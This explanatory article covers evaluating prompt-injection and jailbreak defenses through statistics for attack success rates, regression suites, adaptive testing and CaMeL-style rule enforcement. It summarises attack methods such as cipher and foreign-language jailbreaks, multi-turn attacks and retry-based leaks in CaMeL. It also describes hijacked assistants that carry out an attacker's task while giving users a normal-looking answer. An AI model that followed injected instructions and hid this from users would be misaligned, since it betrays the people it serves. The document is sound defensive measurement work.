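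With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5. One safeguard looks for injected instructions in incoming content, and another blocks dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both, so this result reflects the whole product rather than the model's training.

Anthropic's comparison can't rank Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fairly, because the attacks it used came from a competition in which people had attacked that model. Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive search against Gemini 4 Argon isn't comparable with 15 replayed attempts either.

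OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped static tests that their models nearly always pass. VentureBeat pointed out that the April 2026 GPT-5.5 card covered prompt injection only with known attacks on connectors, the links to services such as email. GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8% on that test, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score. OpenAI dropped the test from the Astra card, and Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason.

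### How far a repair spreads

Companies can't wait until the next model to address each reported attack. OpenAI writes in its original GPT-5.6 system card that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. The value of such a fix depends on how many related attacks it also stops.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured this for six jailbreak strategies. They gave each defense one or more successful examples of every strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at various harmful requests, and the defense learned from those. They tested each defense on new requests that used the same strategies and on unseen variants of those strategies. For example, after a defense had learned from requests written in a letter-shifting cipher or number codes, they tested it on requests in Morse code.

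Fine-tuning a guardrail filter on the imitations worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would work 0.2% of the time after a 240-fold cut and 3.2% after a 15-fold cut. A fix can therefore protect against attacks well beyond the one that prompted it, although it is much less effective even on close variants.

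Text-matching rules also cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies after one example, but they lost far more of their effect on the variants than the fine-tuned filter did. A team that tested only the original strategies would have judged both fixes successful. Generating more imitations per example made the filter much stronger, so a team with a single reported attack can still broaden its fix considerably.

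These results are a limited guide to current products. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two small models from 2023 and 2024. They chose the variants themselves, so no attacker studied the repaired filter and searched for a way around it. They tuned and tested the filter on harmless prompts from the same dataset, which they acknowledge may partly explain why it blocked so few of them.

The imitations play a role similar to the inner search in the min-max formula, but they stay close to attacks already observed. *AdaptiveGuard*, the later self-updating filter by Yang and colleagues, also learns from observed attacks. GPT-Red searches more widely. For Astra, OpenAI combined the two approaches by rerunning jailbreaks found in earlier testing and using its latest attack models to search for new ones.

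Rapid repair also requires the company to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognize a successful jailbreak after the response has gone out. Indirect injections can be harder to spot, because an assistant may carry out the attacker's task and then give the user a normal-looking answer. If nobody notices, the company has no example to base a repair on.

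## What a clean test run proves in numbers

If a team tries 300 attacks on a product and none works, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0%. The true rate could still be above zero, since a run of 300 will usually miss a weakness that only one attack in a thousand can exploit. The team can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the true rate, but only if it picked the attacks in the right way.

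### The rule of three

If every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the results are independent, the chance that all *N* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 300 attacks, the chance of a clean run is 74% if *p* is 0.1%, 5% if *p* is 1%, and about one in five million if *p* is 5%. A clean run is therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 5% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

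If none of *N* attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is about 3/*N*, a result known as the rule of three. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made the result less than 5% likely, so the bound is the largest value they can't reject, which solves (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*N*. If 0 of 300 attacks succeed, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 tests with no successful attacks.

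The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends for small medical trials. It differs enough from the shortcut to matter only in short runs. After ten clean tests, the exact bound is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%.

Medical researchers use the rule of three when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a team with 30 clean attack tests gets an upper bound of about 10%, but that number mostly reflects how few tests the team ran.

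*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In attack testing, thoroughness depends on the judge. If a judge detects only 60% of successful attacks, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 1% on the rate of detected successes after 300 clean tests, so the upper limit on the true rate is 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%.

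### When the bound does not apply

The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- The team drew the attacks at random from the population it wants to make a claim about.
- The results are independent, so one failed attack doesn't make the next failure more likely.
- Neither the product nor the mix of attacks has changed since the test.
- Nobody used these attacks to build, tune or choose the fix.
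- The judge catches every success, or the team has corrected for those it misses.

Near-copies violate the second assumption. If the 300 attacks come from five templates, and all the attacks from a template succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run five tests. The exact bound for five clean tests is 45%.

Tuning a product on the test suite breaks the fourth assumption, and adding more cases doesn't fix this. The rule works because a clean run would be unlikely if the true rate were high. But a team that keeps changing its product until all 300 attacks fail will get a clean run whatever the true rate is, so the run doesn't rule out a high rate. The team could expand the suite to 30,000 attacks, tune the product until those fail too, and calculate a bound of 0.01% that would be just as meaningless.

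An attacker who searches for attacks that work breaks the first assumption. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, each weaker model succeeded 0 times out of 100 against Gemini 4 Argon, which gives an upper bound of 3% on that model's success rate. Argon succeeded 13% of the time when it attacked itself. The 3% bound could still be correct for the weaker models in similar scenarios, but it doesn't cover a stronger attacker.

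Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that the tester has to define first, by stating what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how often, and what information and resources the attacker gets. A confidence interval only accounts for chance variation in the sample, so it can't correct for measuring the wrong quantity. They compare this to a drug trial that sets three-year survival on one treatment against two-year survival on another. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison fair.

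### Running one attack many times

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If a stored attack works on 10% of tries, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and the team may mark the weakness as fixed. Thirty runs would have about a 96% chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that succeeds at rate *p*, the team needs about 3/*p* runs, which is the rule of three applied in reverse.

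*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes sending each attack many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and measuring its success rate. In a one-try test, an attack that works 60% of the time and one that works 2% of the time can both appear as a single success.

Repeated runs of the same attack text are nearly independent if the model's randomness is on. The rule of three is therefore quite trustworthy for bounding that text's success rate, even when the text comes from a suite used to tune the fix. If a stored attack fails 300 times in a row, the team can be fairly sure that this exact text works less than 1% of the time on this version of the product, but the result doesn't show how often a reworded version would work.

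Rates for individual attacks also show differences in difficulty that an average hides. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. The average one-try ASR stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became far more spread out.

### The chance that the next attack uses a new strategy

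The rule of three treats all attacks alike, but a team with labels for its attacks can also estimate how much it has yet to see. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen category is

number of categories seen exactly once / number of observations

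Suppose outside researchers send 500 attacks to the browser assistant's team, which labels each by its strategy. Twelve strategies appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attack uses a strategy the team has never seen is 12/500, or 2.4%.

This works because any of the 500 attacks could have arrived last. The last attack would have been new to the team only if no other attack shared its strategy, which is true of 12 of the 500. If the next attack comes from the same source in the same way, its chance of being new should also be about 12 in 500.

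With only 12 such strategies, the 2.4% estimate is rough. Eight would have given 1.6%, and 16 would have given 3.2%. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a general upper limit of 1/*n* on the method's average squared error after *n* observations. For 500 attacks, that limit allows a typical error of up to 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

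*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library. In the first 12 hours, it generated 63.6 million inputs and caused no crashes. Exactly 447 paths through the code had been taken by only one input each, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447 / 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was 0.8 in a million.

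This figure is also an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a flaw that testing has not yet found. Böhme counted a path with a crash and the same path without one as different categories, so a first crash would always belong to a new category, but most new categories would not be crashes. A security team can do the same by labeling each attack with both its strategy and its result. Otherwise the 2.4% leaves out new wordings of familiar strategies, which may succeed where the old wordings failed.

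An attack can also use several strategies at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the usual estimate is too high when new categories tend to appear together. They instead count the observations that contain at least one category seen only once. If the 12 strategies in the example came from nine attacks, the estimate would fall to 9/500, or 1.8%.

A related formula estimates how many strategies are missing, rather than how often they will turn up. If *f*₁ strategies appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, the number still unseen is roughly *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). With 12 seen once and six seen twice, that is 144/12, or 12 missing strategies. Together they would account for only 2.4% of attacks from this source, but an attacker who knows one of them can use it every time.

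These estimates depend on how finely the team divides strategies. If the team treats every change of tone as a new strategy, many more strategies will appear only once, and the estimate will rise without any change in the attacks. The estimates also apply only to attacks from the same source as the sample. Böhme limits his claims to inputs that AFL could have generated from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the residual-risk estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

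### The bias that adaptive sampling adds

AFL doesn't pick its inputs independently. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and changes it further, so one discovery can make the next more likely. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate on six programs, but they could miss sudden progress. After ten minutes on the image library, his method predicted that AFL would have run 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it had run 83.3%.

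*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concludes that when a fuzzer learns from its results, the chance of finding a particular error rises over time, and estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who stops testing when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the test for orders of magnitude longer.

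Correcting for this has proved difficult. Lee and Böhme tested three adjusted estimators on eight programs, using 24-hour runs of adaptive fuzzing. One was still too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two were too high, which is safer, but typically by factors of about 70 and 33. None of this work involved language models, so the errors may differ in size in attack testing. The same cause applies, though, because an attacker who learns from each response is also more likely to succeed later than at the start. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained against Data Sentinel improved suddenly in this way.

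Mode collapse can also make the estimate misleadingly low. If a generator writes 500 attacks that repeat the same three strategies, no strategy appears exactly once, and the formula gives 0%. That may be accurate for the generator's next attack, but a person could use a strategy the generator never produced. To avoid an estimate of zero, Lee and Böhme replace a count of zero with one. That would give 0.2% here, but the estimate would still be based on a narrow source of attacks.

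### How much a pass should change a team's mind

Neither method gives a usable number for a tuned suite, but a team can still use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pass should change its confidence that a fix is general, meaning that it stops most attacks of the relevant kind. The calculation needs the team's confidence before the test, the chance that a general fix would pass, and the chance that a narrow fix, which stops little beyond the listed texts, would pass.

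confidence after a pass = (prior × pass rate if general) / (prior × pass rate if general + (1 − prior) × pass rate if narrow)

All the numbers below are invented. The team starts with 30% confidence that its fix is general. A general fix would pass the tuned suite 99% of the time, and a narrow one would pass 95% of the time because the team worked on the fix until it passed. A pass raises the team's confidence to 0.30 × 0.99 / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95), or about 31%. The table gives the same calculation for two harder tests, along with the confidence after a failure.

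| Test | Pass rate if general | Pass rate if narrow | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned regression suite | 0.99 | 0.95 | 31% | 8% |
| Held-out test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 66% | 5% |
| Adaptive test | 0.50 | 0.02 | 91% | 18% |

How strongly a pass suggests that a fix is general depends on the ratio of a general fix's pass rate to a narrow fix's. This ratio is 1.04 for the tuned suite, 4.5 for the held-out test and 25 for the adaptive test. Passing the adaptive test is the best evidence because a narrow fix would hardly ever pass it, even though a general fix is also less likely to pass it than either of the others.

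Passing the tuned suite raises the team's confidence by one point, while failing lowers it by 22. A failure also means that a stored attack works again, so the product has a specific weakness that somebody already knows how to exploit, even if the fix is general in other respects. Böhme quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and replies that testing can at least make their absence more or less likely. But Böhme's argument relies on a sampling process that a tuned suite doesn't have.

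The team should read the response before treating a failure as real, because even an accurate judge will probably make some mistakes over hundreds of cases.

Failing the adaptive test lowers confidence in the fix less than failing the other tests does, because even a general fix fails it half the time in this example. The team still has to deal with the working attack that the test found.

Rerunning a tuned suite on an unchanged product adds almost no evidence that a fix is general, because a narrow fix that passed once will almost certainly pass again. If the team multiplied in the ratio of 1.04 for each of 100 nightly passes, the formula would wrongly raise its confidence from 30% to 96%. Reruns are still useful for catching changes that undo the fix.

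The label "adaptive" doesn't guarantee a high ratio either. If a weak adaptive attacker would fail against 90% of general fixes and 60% of narrow ones, surviving that attacker raises confidence that a fix is general only from 30% to 39%. Reusing a held-out test weakens it in a similar way, because picking the best of many fixes on the same attacks makes a narrow fix more likely to pass. A team rarely knows these probabilities precisely, but writing them down forces it to estimate how often a narrow fix would have passed the same test.

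### Reporting a rate with its attempts and interval

When some attacks succeed, a report needs a confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR). If attackers break 12 of 300 independent cases, the ASR is 4%, and a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. A new version that scores 3% on a similar sample may not be safer.

Repeated runs can make the interval too narrow. Suppose a team runs 100 cases ten times each, and 80 of the 1,000 responses are successful attacks. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives an interval from 6.5% to 9.8%. If the successes all came from eight cases where the attack worked every time, the repeat runs added no information, and the right interval is the one for 8 of 100, from 4.1% to 15.0%. Most real results lie between these extremes. The team can account for this by calculating a rate for each case, then computing the interval from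 those 100 rates. Adding new cases usually narrows the interval more than rerunning old ones.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Vicuna, an older open model. One method rewrites the request and could generate up to 25 responses per request. The other uses a science-fiction template and generated one. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed both methods up to five responses, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They had also reduced rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the reversal isn't due to the number of responses alone.

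The scoring rule can affect the ASR even more. In the same study, attacks translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had an ASR of 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

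Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state what counts as success, check the judge, give competing attacks equal numbers of responses, and report how failures build up over repeated tries. For a product team, a result in that form might read:

> The test ran version 4.2 at default temperature against 300 injection attack cases from outside researchers, none of which had been used in tuning. Each case was attempted ten times, with no feedback to the attacker. An attempt counted as a success if a code check found that private data had left the account. At least one attempt succeeded in 12 of the 300 cases (4.0%, 95% interval 2.3–6.9%), and 30 of the 3,000 individual attempts succeeded (1.0%).

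In the invented report, 1.0% is the average chance that one attempt works, and 4.0% is the share of cases an attacker could break by trying the same text ten times. The interval around the 4.0% accounts for chance in which 300 cases the team drew. The 4.0% applies only to attackers who resend the same text unchanged.

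## Which security claims a regression suite can support

A release note for the browser assistant might say that it passed 412 security tests. One reader might conclude that the team fixed last month's bugs, and another might conclude that attackers can't get through. The table lists five claims a company might want to make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a tuned regression suite adds |
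|---|---|---|
| This attack no longer works | Repeated runs of the stored attack on the current version | All the evidence |
| This change reopened nothing known | The whole suite, before and after the change, compared case by case | All the evidence, for attacks in the suite |
| Copied public attacks mostly fail | A representative sample of public attacks | Some, depending on how many of those attacks it contains |
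| New attacks mostly fail | Held-out attacks from people who haven't seen the suite | Almost nothing |
| A determined attacker will fail | Strong adaptive attacks by people who know the defense | Nothing |

The first claim applies to one attack text and one version of the product. A team needs about 30 runs without a successful attack to rule out even a 10% success rate with 95% confidence, according to the rule of three.

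Matching totals aren't enough to support the second claim. If the old and new versions each block 395 of the 412 attacks, the new version may still have started blocking five attacks and stopped blocking five others. Braintrust therefore advises teams to review individual cases as well as the total. It also suggests scheduled reruns for products built on a hosted model, because the provider can change the model even when the product's own code stays the same.

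The third claim depends on what share of the attacks that people copy are already in the suite, and a company that doesn't know this share can't calculate the ASR for copied attacks. If the suite contains 80% of these attacks and they all fail, and 30% of the rest work, the ASR is 6%.

The suite supports the first three claims but gives little support to the fourth. In the earlier Bayesian example, passing a tuned suite raised the team's confidence in a general fix by only one percentage point.

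No test fully supports the fifth claim. Nasr and colleagues write that experiments can't prove a defense robust and can only fail to prove it broken. A company can still report which attackers failed and how many attempts they had. The number of attempts matters a lot. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding test, which put the attack success rate at 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100.

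A failure in the suite can still disprove the stronger claims. If a stored attack works, a determined attacker can simply send it.

### What suites do well

The best argument for a suite is that it catches old faults with little effort. Once the team has stored an attack and written a scoring rule, each rerun takes only some computing time, and nobody has to recheck the finding by hand. Braintrust, which sells software for this purpose, says outside testers can then spend their paid hours on untested parts of the product.

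A suite also gives every version the same attacks. If a different red team tests each version, a difference in the results may come from the teams. With a fixed suite, a difference comes from the versions or from randomness in the model's responses. The comparison is fair only if the developers tuned both versions to the suite or neither, because a patched version will nearly always do better than the unpatched one on the attacks used to write the patch.

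A product that blocks known attacks will stop people who only copy them. How much this helps depends on who attacks AI products in practice.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. In the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, they found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also studied about 9,000 samples from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. In the few they examined in detail, attackers had used tricks known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defense that works only against attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having, because such attackers are more common.

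But a simple attack isn't necessarily copied from a known one. The vast majority of the 9,000 samples were unlike anything in the detector's training data, so testing it on known phishing pages would have been a poor way to predict how it handled them. The researchers looked only at pages that had confused the detector, so unfamiliar pages were probably more common in the sample than in ordinary traffic.

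Attackers who don't compute gradients can still search for attacks that work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that such an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Most of the attacks that broke the twelve defenses didn't use gradients either.

Phishing pages also differ from prompts, and there seems to be no good public measurement of how often people attack AI products with published prompts. A company can estimate this for its own product by comparing the attacks in its logs with public collections. The estimate will probably be too high, because the company is more likely to notice an attack it already knows.

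Nasr and colleagues argue that success on static tests gives only "a false sense of security", because the test sets are small enough to overfit and real attacks will differ from them. This is a strong objection to citing a clean test run as evidence for either of the last two claims in the table. The suite is still useful for catching returning faults, since that doesn't depend on how the product handles new attacks.

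They also write that defenses with near-zero attack success rates (ASRs) on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Their results only partly support this. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the adaptive search reached 96%. But PIGuard, which had a static ASR of 0%, held up best against it.

### Whether static scores rank products correctly

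A static test that underestimates every product's ASR could still help a buyer if it ranked the products correctly. Six of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo used the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results can be compared. Excluding ties, the static and adaptive tests ranked 10 of 13 pairs of defenses the same way. However, five of the six defenses had an adaptive ASR of at least 90%, so a buyer who used the static ranking to choose among those five would have gained very little.

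Rankings of whole models can change much more. Among four Claude models that Anthropic tested, Sonnet 5 was the worst against replayed attacks and the best in two harder tests. Cisco found larger reversals among 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In that study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco sent each model 2,006 single adversarial prompts, then tested the models with 6,986 attacks in conversations of several messages. Attack success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for the single prompts and from 8% to 88% for the conversations.

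The table shows eight of the 15 models. The single-turn figures for Nova 2 Lite and Nova Lite come from adding the reported gap to the multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
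| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but 17 points worse in conversations. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The study had about 97 conversations per model, with nearly five attacks in each. Even if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, the margin of error would be about 10 points.

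The three Nova models' lower success rates for multi-turn attacks look odd, because an attacker who can send several messages can also send just one. If a single prompt works on Nova Micro 65% of the time, an attacker with a whole conversation should be able to do at least as well on the same goals. The lower multi-turn rates suggest that Cisco's multi-turn attacks were a poor fit for the Nova models, or that the two tests had different goals. The goals do seem to have differed, since the highest single-turn rates were for hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, while the multi-turn categories included murder and extracting the system prompt. A model that produces profanity when asked would do badly on the single-turn test without being easier to attack in general.

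A buyer worried about the worst case could use the higher of each model's two rates as a rough guide. By that measure, GPT-5.4 (25%) ranks as safer than Nova 2 Lite (34%), as it did on single prompts. But Gemini 3 Pro (73%) still ranks as less safe than Nova Micro (65%), although it looked much safer on single prompts. Some of the reversals therefore matter even by this stricter measure.

A multi-turn attack can be static, because someone can write five messages in advance and send them regardless of how the model replies. Conley and Chang define their multi-turn setting as one where the attacker can adapt, but that doesn't show how much each message depended on the model's previous answer. These attacks also didn't target a particular product's defenses, because Cisco tested base models without a company's own system prompt or filters.

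Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if buyers believe that no model is safe by itself. SC World quotes Cisco's conclusion that security has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring. The attack success rates come from prompts that Cisco selected partly because they often succeed, and Conley and Chang acknowledge that the rates aren't estimates of how often attacks work in the real world.

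Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 percentage points. A test result therefore applies to a model with the settings used in the test, and a team that changes a setting should run the suite again.

Conley and Chang also recommend regression tests, and suggest holding a release for review if the ASR rises by more than three percentage points for any of the three most successful kinds of prompt or the three weakest content types. They chose three points because the largest margin of error for a model's single-turn score was 2.1. That margin applies to all 2,006 prompts, and a single category has far fewer. With 100 prompts and an ASR of 30%, the margin is about nine points. Using the same prompts each time reduces the noise, but a three-point rise in one category could still easily be due to chance.

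### When a fixed rule limits the system's actions

The evidence needed for the strongest claim changes if ordinary program code decides what the system may do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known example. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan as a short program.
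2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from an email or web page, a second model extracts it. This quarantined model has no tools, and the interpreter treats its answer as data.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

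Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. An injected comment in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads it, but it could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. A rule allowing messages only to addresses from a trusted source would block the message because the address came from the channel, even if the address really was Bob's.

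The attacker's wording doesn't affect the rule, so the team can test far fewer cases than all possible attacks. If the assistant has eight actions that need protection and values can come from three kinds of source, there are 24 combinations, and the rule determines the correct result for each. A regression suite can include all 24 and test whether the code implements the rule, as regression tests do in ordinary software.

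This approach has done well in static tests. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every injection of the kind it was designed to stop. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), reworded injections made a small agent trained with SecAlign leak a secret in 32.5% of cases. With CaMeL, the rate was 0%, because the model that read the attack never had access to the secret.

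Evidence from adaptive attacks, which are written with knowledge of the defense, is more limited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also tested Progent, another system that checks each tool call against fixed rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack reached 2.6%. The test used one small model and one attack template, so a stronger attacker might do better.

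Code that enforces a rule can also have bugs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in CaMeL. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a variable, "rich", to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret. A later step can then email an outsider if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, acknowledges that its version has the same flaw.

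The second leak comes from retries. CaMeL runs inside a loop that can try again after a rule blocks an action, and whether the rule blocks it may depend on a secret. Each retry can reveal one more yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough retries reveal all of it. Replaying a collection of injection texts would probably not find either leak, because both depend on how the program runs. A team can add a regression test for each leak once it is known.

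A system can enforce its rules perfectly and still permit actions that the company using it wanted to prevent, because the rules themselves may have gaps. CaMeL's rules, for example, examine one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security-operations agent, including one that cut a computer off the network without the required approval. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one. The researchers had designed the plans to go beyond what such rules can express, so one in seven isn't a typical detection rate.

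Other gaps come from the assumptions behind the rules. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, including any attacker's text the user pastes into it. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (a 2026 survey) warns that several permitted data flows may be harmful in combination. Rules about tool calls also won't prevent an attacker from putting false statements in a web page that the assistant can then repeat in its summary.

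Rules can also block useful work. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that the system completed. A team under pressure to restore the lost tasks may loosen the rules.

### A sample release statement

A company can avoid most of these misunderstandings by reporting each kind of test separately. The statement below is for an invented version of the browser assistant. The intervals assume that the cases are independent.

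> We tested version 5.0 with reasoning on and all other settings at their defaults. An attack succeeded if the assistant tried to send private data out of the user's account, which we checked with ordinary code. We ran each of our 412 stored attacks 30 times, and none succeeded. We tuned the product on these attacks, so this result doesn't predict how it will handle others. We also tried 200 attacks that appeared in public after our last fix, once each, and three succeeded (1.5%, 95% interval 0.5–4.3%). An outside team wrote 250 new attacks without seeing our stored ones. We tried each once, and 20 succeeded (8.0%, interval 5.2–12.0%). Two outside testers read our design documents and attacked 40 scenarios, with up to 200 attempts and three hours for each. They succeeded in 14 (35%, interval 22–50%). The assistant must ask the user before it sends or posts anything. We tested this rule on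 all 24 combinations of action and data source, and the assistant asked every time. It also asked in every successful attack above, but we did not test how often users would approve a harmful action. Of 500 legitimate requests, 100 of which resembled attacks, the assistant wrongly refused 9 (1.8%).

The company could fairly claim that its stored attacks no longer work and that most new attacks fail on the first try. It couldn't claim that a determined attacker will fail, because two people got the assistant to attempt a leak in about a third of the scenarios. In those cases, only the user's decision could prevent the leak. The company should also state the three-hour limit, because the number of attempts alone doesn't measure effort. In a 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution.

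The company also shouldn't combine the results into one score. Together, the four sets of attacks contain 902 cases and 37 successes, an attack success rate of 4.1%. Adding 1,000 more stored attacks that the product already blocks would lower that figure to 1.9% without making the product any safer.
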